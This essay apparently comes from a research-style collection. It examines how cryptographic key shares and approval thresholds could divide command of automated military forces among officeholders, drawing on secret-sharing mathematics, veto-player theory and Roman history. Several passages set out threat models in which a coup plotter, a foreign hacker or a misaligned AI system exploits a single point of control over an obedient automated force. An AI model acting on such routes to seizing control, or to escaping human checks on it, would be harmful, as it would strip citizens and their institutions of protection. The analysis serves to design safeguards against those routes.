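# Who should hold the keys to automated armed forces: dividing command authority among executive, legislative, judicial and military officeholders

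## Why automated forces raise the question of who holds the keys

Under divided command authority, a military force acts only after several officeholders have approved the order. Armies have seldom worked that way. They usually put one commander at the top and rely on law, politics and subordinates to restrain that commander. American doctrine gives the president command even of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

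Automation offers a new way to divide command. Engineers can build a drone, or the software that coordinates thousands of drones, to reject any order without a valid cryptographic signature, and they can split the key that produces the signature among several people. No president or general could then deploy the force alone. The harder, political question is which officeholders should hold part of the key and how many of them must agree.

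### How soldiers check orders, and what automation removes

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes an army as a network of people who turn general orders into specific ones. A government tells its forces to take and hold an island, and officers at each level break that order down until someone tells a crew to steer a ship to given coordinates. Those at the top control what happens on the ground only because nearly everyone in between obeys. But an officer may question an order that does not fit what the unit can see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, meaning any ordinary soldier could see it was illegal. Because officers have this small amount of discretion, a corrupt order from the top does not automatically reach every unit.

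The margin has mattered in practice. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by the research organisation Forethought, which also published Torges's article, says that some South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch in 1983, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. He kept bad information from people who might have ordered a response, a check that is distinct from refusing orders and that also disappears if machines do the reporting.

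However, soldiers are an imperfect safeguard against coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and plotters normally needed armed people to go along with them.

Automated systems have begun to replace people at the bottom of the chain of command. In the "loyal wingman" model, of which the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft is an example, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which have no pilots who might hesitate. A lead drone that takes on an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and works out the individual manoeuvres for the swarm removes the next human up the chain. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this process before a single person commands a fully autonomous network. The danger grows well before that limiting case, because it depends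 on how few points of control command a decisive share of the force. A foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup, or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could exploit such a point.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the same problem from the ruler's side. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their ability to withdraw cooperation spreads power. A leader whose machines obey without reserve no longer has to win anyone over. The whole army would not have to be automated first, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. The three expect militaries to be cautious. But they worry that a head of state already has a legitimate claim to obedience and can press for systems that put his orders first, that designers will struggle to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about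 the law, and that a war scare will cut testing short. They acknowledge that their argument assumes machines far more capable than those of 2025, and there is no historical case to test it against.

Their rule for military systems is that no single person should control enough of them to stage a coup. They sketch two ways to achieve this. An army could keep its existing chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so a general could use the larger force only through those officers. Or a large force could act as a whole but take its orders from a group. Several people would have to approve each order, with more required for a larger change of objective, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Splitting the force among junior officers preserves something like the old room for subordinates to refuse orders, but it gives up the savings in staff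 and time expected from automation. Joint approval, of which command keys are one form, keeps the speed of automation at lower levels but leaves all the judgement to the people at the top.

### Which safeguard the keys provide

Torges borrows his classification of safeguards from nuclear command, where a few people have long controlled overwhelming force. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which cryptographic authentication and hardened communications are meant to ensure. Containment limits how much of the force any one point of control can reach, so that a compromise there causes a partial catastrophe rather than a total one. Soundness of command concerns the quality of the order itself, and is protected by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by having those downstream refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality.

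Split keys use the tools of integrity to achieve soundness. Commanders have every reason to want integrity, which protects against hackers and faulty machines. Soundness typically requires their agreement too, but Torges observes that they often resist it because it constrains them. Some of this resistance may be sincere. In its policy ideas, Forethought concedes that safeguards of this sort can slow the adoption of military AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to a foreign rival.

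The main alternative to splitting the keys is to train the machines to refuse unlawful orders. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a case where this is difficult. A general orders an automated corps into Washington to secure the Capitol and supplies a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memorandum arrives through verified channels and finds the deployment lawful. The AI judges the reasoning unsound, but it cannot know that the new head of the office is an associate of the general. Complying may assist a coup, while refusing would put the AI's own reading of the law above that of a body entitled to give one. If the keys are split, people make that decision before the order goes out. It is just as difficult for them, and an army could reasonably want both safeguards.

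### Shares, thresholds and access structures

A command key share is one officeholder's part of the cryptographic authority without which an automated force will not accept an order. Under a threshold rule, written t-of-n, an order becomes valid once any t of the n holders approve it. For example, the president, the defence secretary, the majority leader of the legislature, a senior judge and the senior military officer could each hold one share. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an operation would need approval from any three of them.

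A standard construction uses the equation of a curve. The secret key is a number s. The system picks two random numbers a and b and forms f(x) = s + ax + bx², with all the arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. The president receives f(1), the defence secretary f(2), and so on up to f(5). Three points determine such a curve, so any three holders can calculate f(0), which is s. Two points are compatible with every possible value of s, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. A military system would more sensibly have each holder's device sign the order separately and then combine three partial signatures into one that every machine can check, so that the complete key need never exist in one place where somebody could steal it.

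The access structure is the full list of combinations of holders that can authorise an order. A threshold rule is the simplest kind and treats all holders alike. A compartmented rule requires approval from each of several groups. Suppose it requires one executive holder (the president or the defence secretary) and one legislative holder (the majority leader). The majority leader and the defence secretary could then authorise an order together, but the president, the defence secretary, the judge and the senior officer could not, because their group includes no legislative holder.

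Somebody also has to control changes to the list of keyholders. Davidson imagines a fully automated American military in which thousands of officers each direct a slice of the force, until an AI system receives a lawful order to consolidate control in one terminal. Anyone who holds that terminal, including a thief, then commands the whole force. If one official can lawfully abolish the division of keys, it gives protection only as long as that official leaves it in place. Replacing a keyholder or lowering the threshold therefore needs a rule at least as strict as the one for using force.

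When a machine accepts an order under such a system, it has verified that enough shares were used to approve that exact order, but not that the holders themselves used them. A thief with three working devices would pass the same test, so guards, passwords and similar safeguards are needed to tie each share to its holder. Even if the holders did sign, their signature is no evidence that they were free, informed or right. A defence secretary whom the president can dismiss the same afternoon may give a valid approval while exercising very little independent judgement. The corrupted memorandum in Davidson's scenario could mislead five honest holders as easily as one machine.

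Repetition can also make approval meaningless. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) cites the Therac-25, a 1982 radiation therapy machine that was supposedly safe because an operator confirmed each action. The machine halted so often, and its messages were so obscure, that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six overdose accidents followed, three of them fatal. Officeholders who approve a few major operations a year avoid this problem, but they would face it if they had to sign off on every engagement. So the shares have to be for large decisions. But large decisions are stated in general terms, and holders who approve the taking of an island leave every resulting order to software. Their approval will constrain more if it also sets limits that the machines can check for themselves,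 such as an area, a period and a maximum number of units.

### Starting, continuing and stopping

An operation by human troops can continue only while they obey. An automated operation, once validly ordered, can run on without anyone's further consent, so it needs a separate rule for who can continue it. Suppose three of the five holders approve a deployment. If the approval has no end date, a holder who changes her mind a week later can do nothing about it. If it lapses after seven days unless three holders renew it, her change of mind ends the operation, provided neither of the other two votes to renew. Expiry therefore shifts power from those who first approved the operation to those who doubt it, but it also gives an enemy a date to wait for.

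Stopping the machines could require far fewer keyholders to agree than starting them. Forethought's coup report recommends a remote off-switch under human control for use if the machines attempt a coup, hard-coded so that it does not depend on what a neural network has learned. It leaves open who should hold the switch. If every keyholder had one, any honest keyholder could stop a coup. During an invasion, though, one frightened or bribed keyholder could ground the air defences, and an attacker would need to compromise only one device to do the same. Stopping the machines can also do direct harm when they are protecting a convoy or covering a retreat. These risks would be smaller if a stop order lapsed after a day unless others confirmed it, though a day may be long enough for an invader to succeed.

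*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation arguing for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, counts fast command decisions and operation without a communications link among the real advantages of autonomy. But it says that under those same conditions operators rely most on the machine and the human fail-safe is missing. A unit that has lost its link cannot receive a stop order, but it can still stop at an expiry time set at the start. This is a practical reason to put some of the control over whether an operation continues into the original approval.

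### Where American policy stands

American rules on autonomous weapons mostly concern the people who design and operate them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The directive also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing (quoted in The Cipher Brief, *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*). Forethought points out that the department could rescind this internal policy at any time.

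In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of this into law, in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include some means of intervening or terminating, permit manual control if they fail, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft forbids the use of AI for decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and the committee wants a new robotics and autonomous systems command to handle training, doctrine and operational use. These clauses give commanders and operators the means to intervene but, according to the Arms Control Association's account, include no provision for a second approval from outside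 the chain of command.

The draft was not yet law in mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed negotiating and passing a final act among Congress's remaining tasks. Democrats won both chambers that month and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Funding is moving faster than the rules. The administration's fiscal 2027 request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

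According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the administration pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop the safeguards that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from military systems. A supplier's terms have much less authority over military command than a statute would, but the dispute fits Torges's expectation that commanders resist checks on their own orders.

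Approval by several parties remains a proposal. Forethought lists it, along with caps on how much autonomous force one person may command, among rules it would like more people to think through. None of these works describes a state that divides command of automated forces among its branches of government, but this is weak evidence that none does, since governments keep much of the detail of military command secret.

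## How a threshold sets vetoes and the risk of deadlock

A threshold sets both how many holders are needed to send an automated force into action and how many are needed to prevent it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three holders can authorise an order and three can block one. Under a 5-of-5 rule, all five must authorise an order and any one can block it. A higher threshold protects better against bad orders but makes good ones harder to authorise, and this trade-off becomes much worse close to unanimity.

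Shamir (1979) had this problem in mind when he designed one of the first threshold schemes in *How to Share a Secret*. He thought such schemes suited "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate, but warned that giving each of them a veto could paralyse the group. Suitable values of t and n would instead let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block the action.

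### What t shares reveal and t − 1 conceal

The curve that hides the key under a 3-of-5 rule comes from Shamir, who uses a polynomial of degree t − 1 for any threshold t. Such a polynomial has t coefficients, so it takes t points to determine it. A 4-of-5 rule therefore adds an x³ term.

Suppose the key is 4, the two random coefficients are 2 and 5, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 13. The curve is f(x) = 4 + 2x + 5x², and the key is f(0). At x = 1 to 5, the curve gives the president 11, the defence secretary 2, the majority leader 3, the judge 1 and the senior officer 9. Every curve of this degree satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the president, the secretary and the majority leader can together calculate 33 − 6 + 3 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 4. The president and the secretary alone would learn nothing about the key, because each of the 13 possible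 values of f(3) would give a different one.

Without the majority leader, the other two can compute only 33 − 6 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The key is therefore 1 plus the leader's number, but that number could be anything from 0 to 12, and so could the key. Because the coefficients are random, every value is equally likely, however much computing power the two have.

A 3-of-5 rule also fits the arrangement Shamir recommends for robustness, with n = 2t − 1. The holders can still recover the key if any two shares are destroyed, and a thief who steals any two learns nothing about it. Under a 4-of-5 rule a thief needs four shares, but losing two makes the key unrecoverable. Shamir also notes that the system can issue new shares of the same key by drawing a new curve. Old and new shares do not combine, so a dismissed defence secretary who kept a copy of his old share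 could use it only with two other old shares. This is a good reason to reissue shares and destroy the old ones whenever an office changes hands.

### Rules that a threshold cannot express

Holders need not have equal shares. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques with a key. The president has three shares, each vice-president has two and each other executive has one, and a signature takes three. The president can sign alone, a vice-president can sign with any one colleague, and three ordinary executives can sign together. If a state copied these weights for its armed forces, its president could still act alone, but his subordinates could also combine their shares and act without him.

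Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, written at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, objected that unequal shares make the most senior people guard the most secret material. He also doubted that rank converts neatly into numbers. Two members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not equal one president, though a president might authorise any two of them to act in stated circumstances. Some decisions need approval from particular groups. Simmons imagined a treaty under which two members of a Russian control team and two of an American team must agree before any action is taken. If each team had three members, an ordinary 4-of-6 rule would let three Americans proceed with one Russian, whereas a compartmented rule would still require two Russians.

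Unequal weights can imitate a compartmented rule in simple cases. If an order needs the majority leader and either the president or the defence secretary, the leader can hold two shares and the other two one each, with a threshold of three. But no set of weights works if the minority leader is added and an order needs either legislative leader and either executive officeholder. The president and the majority leader must together reach the threshold, and so must the secretary and the minority leader, so the four must hold at least twice the threshold. Yet the two executive officeholders must together fall short of it, and so must the two legislators, so the four must also hold less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

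Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, proved that weighted votes with a single threshold cannot implement a rule that accepts A with B, or C with D, but no other pair. For each accepted pair to reach the threshold, its heavier member must hold at least half the required weight. The two heavier members can therefore reach the threshold together, although the rule excludes that pair.

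They get around this limit by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it when an order needs both of two parties, and by giving two people the same number when either will do. In the example, the key 4 could become 9 and 8, which add up to 17 and leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 13. The president and the secretary each receive 9, and the two legislative leaders each receive 8. If the president and the secretary pool their numbers, they still have only 9, so they need a legislative leader to recover the key. Designers can nest these steps, and put ordinary thresholds inside them, to build rules such as "three of five, including at least one legislator".

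Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 that a key can be split to fit any sensible list of combinations of holders. According to Benaloh and Leichter, however, this method could give each of n holders on the order of 2ⁿ shares, or about thirty for five holders and a thousand for ten. Benaloh and Leichter's own method needs fewer shares for many rules, though they concede that most possible rules still require too many once the group is large. With five holders the number of shares hardly matters, so the choice of rule is political.

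In this literature, a sensible list of the groups that can authorise an order is monotone, meaning that a group on the list can still authorise the order if another approver joins it. Such a scheme combines only approvals, so it cannot register an objection. A court's power to veto unlawful orders, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest, would therefore have to take the form of a required approval, and a judge who was asleep or cut off would block an order just as one who thought it illegal would. An army could instead program its machines to wait an hour for the judge's objection, but anyone who jammed the judge's communications would then remove the veto.

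Someone can also hold a veto that the stated threshold does not show. Simmons describes shares that officials distribute in calm conditions but that remain useless, even if all the holders pool them, until someone sends a further piece of information. He meant this for a military alert or the outbreak of war, when there is little time to hand out keys. Whoever controls the activating piece can prevent every order by withholding it. A 3-of-5 system that the president activates therefore requires the president's consent and then three approvals.

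### How often five holders get it right

Suppose each of the five holders approves a proper order with probability 0.9 and an improper one with probability 0.2, and decides independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a proper order passes if exactly three approve (7.3% of cases), exactly four (32.8%) or all five (59.0%), which makes 99.1% in all. The same calculation for each threshold gives:

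| Threshold | Smallest blocking coalition | Proper orders that pass | Improper orders that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 5 | 99.999% | 67.2% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 99.95% | 26.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 91.9% | 0.67% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

Raising the threshold from three approvals to four stops nearly nine-tenths of the improper orders that would otherwise have passed, but also blocks about seven more proper orders in every hundred. Raising it from four to five stops most of the few remaining improper orders, but blocks another thirty-three proper orders in every hundred.

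The probabilities are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If a forged intelligence report raised each holder's chance of approving an improper order to one in two, half of such orders would pass under a 3-of-5 threshold and 19% under 4-of-5. Keeping holders better informed would then do more to prevent improper orders than requiring one extra approval. The figures are also unreliable if holders vote together, as they may when one party controls several branches.

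Absences raise the share of available holders who must approve an order. If one holder is out of reach, a 3-of-5 system needs three of the remaining four and passes a proper order in 94.8% of cases, while a 4-of-5 system needs all four and its pass rate drops to 65.6%. If two are out of reach, a 4-of-5 system cannot act at all, so an enemy who could keep two holders off the network could paralyse the force without corrupting anybody. A holder who refuses every order on principle has the same effect as an absent one. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (George Tsebelis, 2000) finds the same effect of absence in the European Parliament, which needs a majority of all its members to propose certain amendments. That amounts to two-thirds of those present when a quarter of the members are away, and all of those present when half are away.

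### Shares are not power

When holders have unequal shares, the number of shares each has is a poor guide to influence. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains that the index measures influence by counting swings, which are cases where a winning group would lose if a particular member left it. A holder's power is the fraction of all swings that belong to that holder. Lionel Penrose devised the measure in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965, according to Math in Society's *Calculating Power*. Banzhaf used it to argue that the Nassau County Board of Supervisors' weighted voting was unfair, as Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* notes.

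Suppose one holder has three of the six shares and three others have one each. If an order needs four shares, seven groups can approve it, each made up of the large holder and at least one small holder. The large holder is essential to all seven groups and so has seven swings. Each small holder is essential only when paired with the large holder alone, and so has one swing. The large holder has seven of the ten swings, or 70% of the power. If an order needs five shares, there are four winning groups. The large holder has four swings and each small holder has two, so the large holder's power falls to 40%. If an order needs all six shares, everyone must agree, and each holder has one swing and 25% of the power.

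So a legislature that wanted to limit a president's power over the force could raise the quota without changing his shares. An officeholder can also have a share but no influence. Suppose three holders have three shares each, a judge has one, and an order takes six. The judge can never turn a losing group into a winning one.

The index has a serious gap for this purpose because it adds together the power to act and the power to prevent action. If the quota in the first example is lowered from four to three, the large holder can act alone, as Shamir's company president can, but the index still gives him 70%. With a quota of three, he can start a war without asking anyone, though the other three can also start one without him. With a quota of four, he needs a partner to start a war but can stop any war. Anyone who designs a key system should count the two powers separately.

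Other measures give different figures. The Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often each holder completes the winning group across all the orders in which supporters could join, gives the large holder 75%, 50% and 25% at quotas of four, five and six. *A Priori Voting Power* discusses the objection that all such measures are worthless because they ignore how people actually vote. The objection is stronger for a sitting cabinet, where a defence secretary may never vote differently from the president, than for a rule written for officeholders who have not yet been elected.

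### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offer a general way to choose a threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask which rule a rational person would want for a group before knowing what it will have to decide. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs. External cost is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against his interests. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because he can then veto anything that hurts him. Decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

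The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Dictatorship would be the best rule if the only aim were to minimize that time and effort.

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock attribute the steep rise in decision costs near unanimity to the lack of alternatives. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a majority leader who demands a new shipyard in return for her approval may get nothing, because the other four can go ahead without her. Under a 5-of-5 rule, every holder has a veto, much as each deputy had in the old Polish parliament, and can demand nearly the whole value of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock cite towns where a zoning change needs the consent of 80% of nearby owners, which they think is much easier to get than 100%. These percentages correspond to 4-of-5 and 5-of-5. The table's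 59.0% for unanimity is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone votes honestly on the merits of the order and so leaves out this bargaining.

The table can still show roughly where the balance lies. Suppose there are nine proper orders for every improper one. Requiring a fourth approval blocks a further 5.1% of improper orders and a further 7.3% of proper ones, so it is worthwhile if letting an improper order through does at least 13 times as much harm as blocking a proper one. Requiring a fifth is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 460 times as great. A military takeover of the capital might well be 460 times worse than a postponed raid abroad, but it is hard to say that it would be 460 times worse than blocking an order to defend the country.

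Buchanan and Tullock similarly concluded that different activities of ordinary government need different rules. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity where a decision could strip them of established rights, and to accept a lower threshold for routine public business. By analogy, an order to use force at home should need more approvals than an order to shoot down incoming missiles.

A rule that lets any member commit the group is worse than one that lets only a single named person do so, because it exposes everyone to the worst judgement in the group. With the probabilities used above, a president with sole authority would issue an improper order in 20% of cases, while a 1-of-5 rule would allow one in 67%. Spare keys meant to let the force respond if the president is killed would therefore be dangerous if each worked alone.

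Their theory fits keyholders imperfectly. External cost disappears at unanimity only if everyone affected has a vote, and the citizens whom an automated army might turn on hold no shares. Five officials could unanimously agree to postpone an election. Unanimity also protects people only from action, not from a failure to act. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, criticises the whole ideal of government by consent and argues that vulnerability to other people's authority seems inescapable. A holder who blocks the defence of a border province, for example, has made a decision for everyone who lives there without their consent.

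### Distance between holders

In practice, holders refuse because they want different things, but the probabilities treat approval as a chance event. Tsebelis's work on legislatures is more useful here. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. The winset of the status quo is the set of alternatives that enough players prefer to it, so little can change when the winset is small.

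Suppose the five holders disagree about how many drones to send to a border that now has none. The president wants 90, the defence secretary 80, the senior officer 60, the majority leader 20 and the judge 10. Each prefers whichever number is closer to his or her own. The judge therefore prefers any number under 20 to none, the majority leader any number under 40, and the officer any number under 120. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the winset (the numbers that enough holders prefer to none) runs from 1 to 19 drones. Under a 4-of-5 rule it runs from 1 to 39, and under a 3-of-5 rule from 1 to 119.

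Tsebelis's diagrams have two dimensions, which here might be the number of drones and the length of their stay. Each player accepts any point inside a circle that is centred on his favourite point and passes through the status quo. If all must agree, they can choose only points where every circle overlaps. Adding a veto player either shrinks this overlap or leaves it unchanged. Moving a player farther from the others along the same line has the same kind of effect. For example, if the judge wanted 5 drones instead of 10, the most that all five players could agree on would fall from 19 to 9.

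Some veto players do not make change any harder to approve. In the 5-of-5 case, the defence secretary's view lies between those of the president and the judge. He prefers any change that both of them prefer to the status quo, because if they are both on the proposal's side of the midpoint between it and the status quo, so is everyone between them. In Tsebelis's term, the president and the judge absorb him. They also absorb the officer and the majority leader, so the five required approvals amount to two vetoes. Tsebelis reasons that in the United States, one disciplined party controlling the presidency and both houses of Congress would count as a single veto player, though he notes that American parties are not that disciplined.

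An absorbed holder is still of some use, because a thief has to steal his key as well as the others and because his views may change. He also matters more under a rule that does not require every holder to approve. For example, if the secretary lost his share and the rule became 3-of-4, the largest deployment that could pass would fall from 119 drones to 39.

The person who drafts the order has an advantage that isn't apparent from who holds the keys. Tsebelis calls this agenda control, meaning that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick his favorite point in the winset. If only the president may propose orders, he gets the 90 drones he wants at 3-of-5 but has to settle for 39 at 4-of-5. If the majority leader drafts instead, she gets the 20 she wants. Dividing the keys therefore still leaves the president a good deal of control if only he can write orders.

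If a committee holds a share and votes by majority, the theory predicts that a deal will be easier to reach when the committee is divided than when it is united, because different majorities within it can accept different offers. A legislature might therefore provide a firmer check by giving its share to one leader instead of a committee, although one leader is also easier to threaten.

The evidence for the theory comes from lawmaking and is mixed. Tsebelis points to the European Community, whose governments had in practice required unanimity until the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in 1987. Hundreds of measures followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But those governments had changed the rule because they wanted a single market, so the rule change doesn't fully explain the result. In the United States, David Mayhew found about as much significant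 legislation under divided government as under unified government, which looks like a failed prediction. Tsebelis answers that the Senate's filibuster, which takes sixty votes to end, forces the parties to cooperate in either case. This is plausible, but it means the theory's predictions depend heavily on counting the vetoes correctly. None of this evidence concerns decisions that a government has to make within minutes.

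### When the status quo is fighting

Vetoes protect the status quo. Tsebelis does not call this good or bad, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. He says "default solution" would be a better term, because doing nothing sometimes leads to a new and worse situation.

Once an automated force attacks, the default changes from not fighting to continuing to fight. Suppose the holders use a 4-of-5 rule for every decision and send 30 drones over the border. Three weeks later, the senior officer and the majority leader conclude that the operation was a mistake and join the judge in wanting to withdraw. They are one vote short, so the president and the defence secretary can keep the operation going, although two holders could not have started it.

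A lower threshold for stopping would avoid this. Suppose holders judge a continuing operation as well as they judged orders, so that each wants to end an improper one with probability 0.8 and a proper one with probability 0.1. If any one holder can stop the force, an improper operation ends in 99.97% of cases and a proper one in 41%. If stopping takes two holders, the figures are 99.3% and 8.1%, and if it takes three, 94.2% and 0.9%. Two seems a good compromise for a single vote, but repeated votes make it more likely that a proper operation will be stopped. If the holders made a fresh judgment each week, a two-holder stop would end a proper four-week operation 29% of the time, and a three-holder stop 3.4%. People's opinions usually last longer than a week, so the true figure for two holders would lie between 8% and 29%.

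Two of five key holders can end an operation if the rule lets any two stop it or requires four to renew it. The two rules differ when holders are silent. If an enemy cuts off two of them, the renewal rule ends the operation at the next deadline, while the stopping rule lets it continue until two of the remaining three object. Renewal therefore protects better against a runaway force, but it is worse in a war against an opponent who can attack communications.

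Whoever writes the stop procedure also influences how often holders will use it, by choosing what the machines do when they stop. They might land, return to base, or hold their ground and fire only in self-defence. Holders who would gladly recall a force may hesitate to ground it while it is under fire.

During an invasion, a high threshold for starting military action favours the invader, because inaction leads to defeat. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for defence on a country's own territory. But somebody would then have to decide which orders count as defence. If a president could describe the occupation of his own capital as protection against attack, he could order it with fewer approvals, although such an order most needs a high threshold.

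## Shared command in Rome and the single veto in Poland

For generations, the Roman Republic and the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth each let a single officeholder stop the state from acting. Rome had about a dozen such officeholders and could legally put one man in charge in an emergency. The Commonwealth had well over a hundred, and its method of getting around their vetoes was legally doubtful. Neither case closely matches command keys, since Roman consuls led their armies in person and the Polish veto applied to laws and taxes rather than battles. But both involved holders who quarrelled, took bribes and looked for ways around the rules, whereas the calculations for five holders assume that everyone votes honestly and independently.

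### Two consuls and ten tribunes

The Romans elected two consuls each year and gave them equal authority to command troops. A magistrate could forbid an act by a colleague of equal or lower rank, so either consul could stop the other. Unlike a holder under a 2-of-2 rule, a consul could act without his colleague's approval, so an absent or undecided colleague did not delay him.

The ten tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them from the magistrates, had a wider veto. Polybius, who explained the Roman system to Greek readers in the second century BC, says in *The Histories* that if one tribune intervened, the Senate could not reach a final decision or even hold a meeting.

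An opponent of a measure therefore had to win over only one of the ten tribunes. *Ab urbe condita* (1912), a translation of Livy's history of Rome, describes senators who tried this in the fifth century BC. A young senator of the Claudian family argued that some tribunes resented colleagues who took all the credit for a popular bill, and would change sides without being paid if leading men spoke to them in the right way. Livy was writing about four centuries later and probably invented the speech, but he evidently expected Roman readers to find the tactic believable.

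A tribune's veto also depended on his staying in office. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform proposed by his colleague Tiberius Gracchus. The veto was absolute in law, but Gracchus got the assembly to vote Octavius out of office, which required only a majority, and then passed the bill.

These vetoes hardly touched military command. The tribunes' power ended about a mile from the city, and the consuls usually led separate armies, so nobody with a consul on campaign could veto his orders. Polybius thought the consuls' power, taken alone, would look despotic. The Senate could restrain a general more slowly, by withholding his army's grain, clothing and pay, or by replacing him when his year ended. He also had to account to the people for his actions when he left office. These powers could end a campaign but could not prevent a battle the next day, and a renewal rule for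 an automated force has the same limit.

### Command by turns at Cannae

When both consuls led the same army, they commanded on alternate days. They did so in 216 BC, when Rome sent Lucius Aemilius Paullus and Gaius Terentius Varro against Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who had invaded Italy two years earlier.

*Livy's History of Rome* describes a cautious Paullus and a reckless Varro who kept undoing each other's work. On one of Paullus's days in command, Roman troops won a skirmish, killed about 1,700 of the enemy and began to chase the rest. Paullus called them back because he feared an ambush, and Varro complained that he had thrown away a chance to end the war. Hannibal, who knew about the quarrel, hid his army behind some hills and left his camp standing as bait, with silver lying on the paths. Varro ordered an advance and turned back only when Paullus sent word that the sacred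 chickens had given a bad omen. Two escaped slaves then revealed the trap.

Near Cannae, Hannibal's cavalry attacked men who were fetching water for one of the Roman camps. The Romans wanted to cross the river and fight at once, and Livy says they held back only because Paullus had command that day. The next day Varro gave the signal for battle without consulting Paullus, who disapproved but followed because he was "bound to support it". As the Roman infantry pushed back Hannibal's centre, his African troops closed in on both sides and his cavalry attacked from behind. Paullus died along with tens of thousands of his men, while Varro escaped.

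In Polybius's similar account, Varro used his day in command, a few days before the battle, to march towards Hannibal across flat, treeless country that suited the Carthaginian cavalry. When Paullus took over, he thought it unwise to fight there but could no longer withdraw safely. In any system of turns, one commander can in this way take away a choice that the next was supposed to have.

These accounts are a poor basis for deciding who was to blame. Samuels (1990), in *The Reality of Cannae*, points out that Polybius wrote some sixty years after the battle, and that most of the Romans who survived to describe it had fled. Livy relied on earlier historians and did not consult the archives. Samuels also sees grounds for doubting that Varro was in command. Sánchez Vendramini (2014), in *A morte de Aemilius Paullus em Cana*, notes that Polybius owed his place in Roman society to Paullus's grandson.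 The ancient writers also disagree about how Paullus died. In Livy, a slingshot wounds him at the start and he later refuses a horse to escape on, while in Polybius he survives the rout of his cavalry unhurt and rides to join the infantry.

Even after the defeat, the Senate praised Varro for not losing faith in the republic, kept him in command of the district of Picenum from 215 to 213, and gave him another command in 208. He may not have made the decision to fight. In Appian's *Hannibalic War*, written in the second century AD, the Romans urge both consuls, as they set out, to fight a decisive battle soon, because a long war was wearing Rome down. Polybius also says that the Senate had decided on a battle and raised eight legions for it instead of the usual four. Rome might have lost in the same way even if the two consuls had agreed.

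Livy's story, even if true, is not evidence against requiring two approvals, because alternating command gave each consul sole authority every other day. If the battle had needed both men's consent, Paullus could have prevented it. Delay would probably have helped Rome, since by Livy's account Hannibal had recently been down to barely ten days' grain. Alternating command exposes an army to its rashest commander in much the same way as a 1-of-2 rule, except that he may have to wait a day for his turn. An enemy who learns the schedule can also choose which commander to fight.

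### The dictator as a way out

When an emergency required a single commander, a Roman consul could name a dictator on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked both consuls, but he had a particular task and served for no more than six months. The consul normally named someone other than himself, so the person who invoked the emergency power did not receive it.

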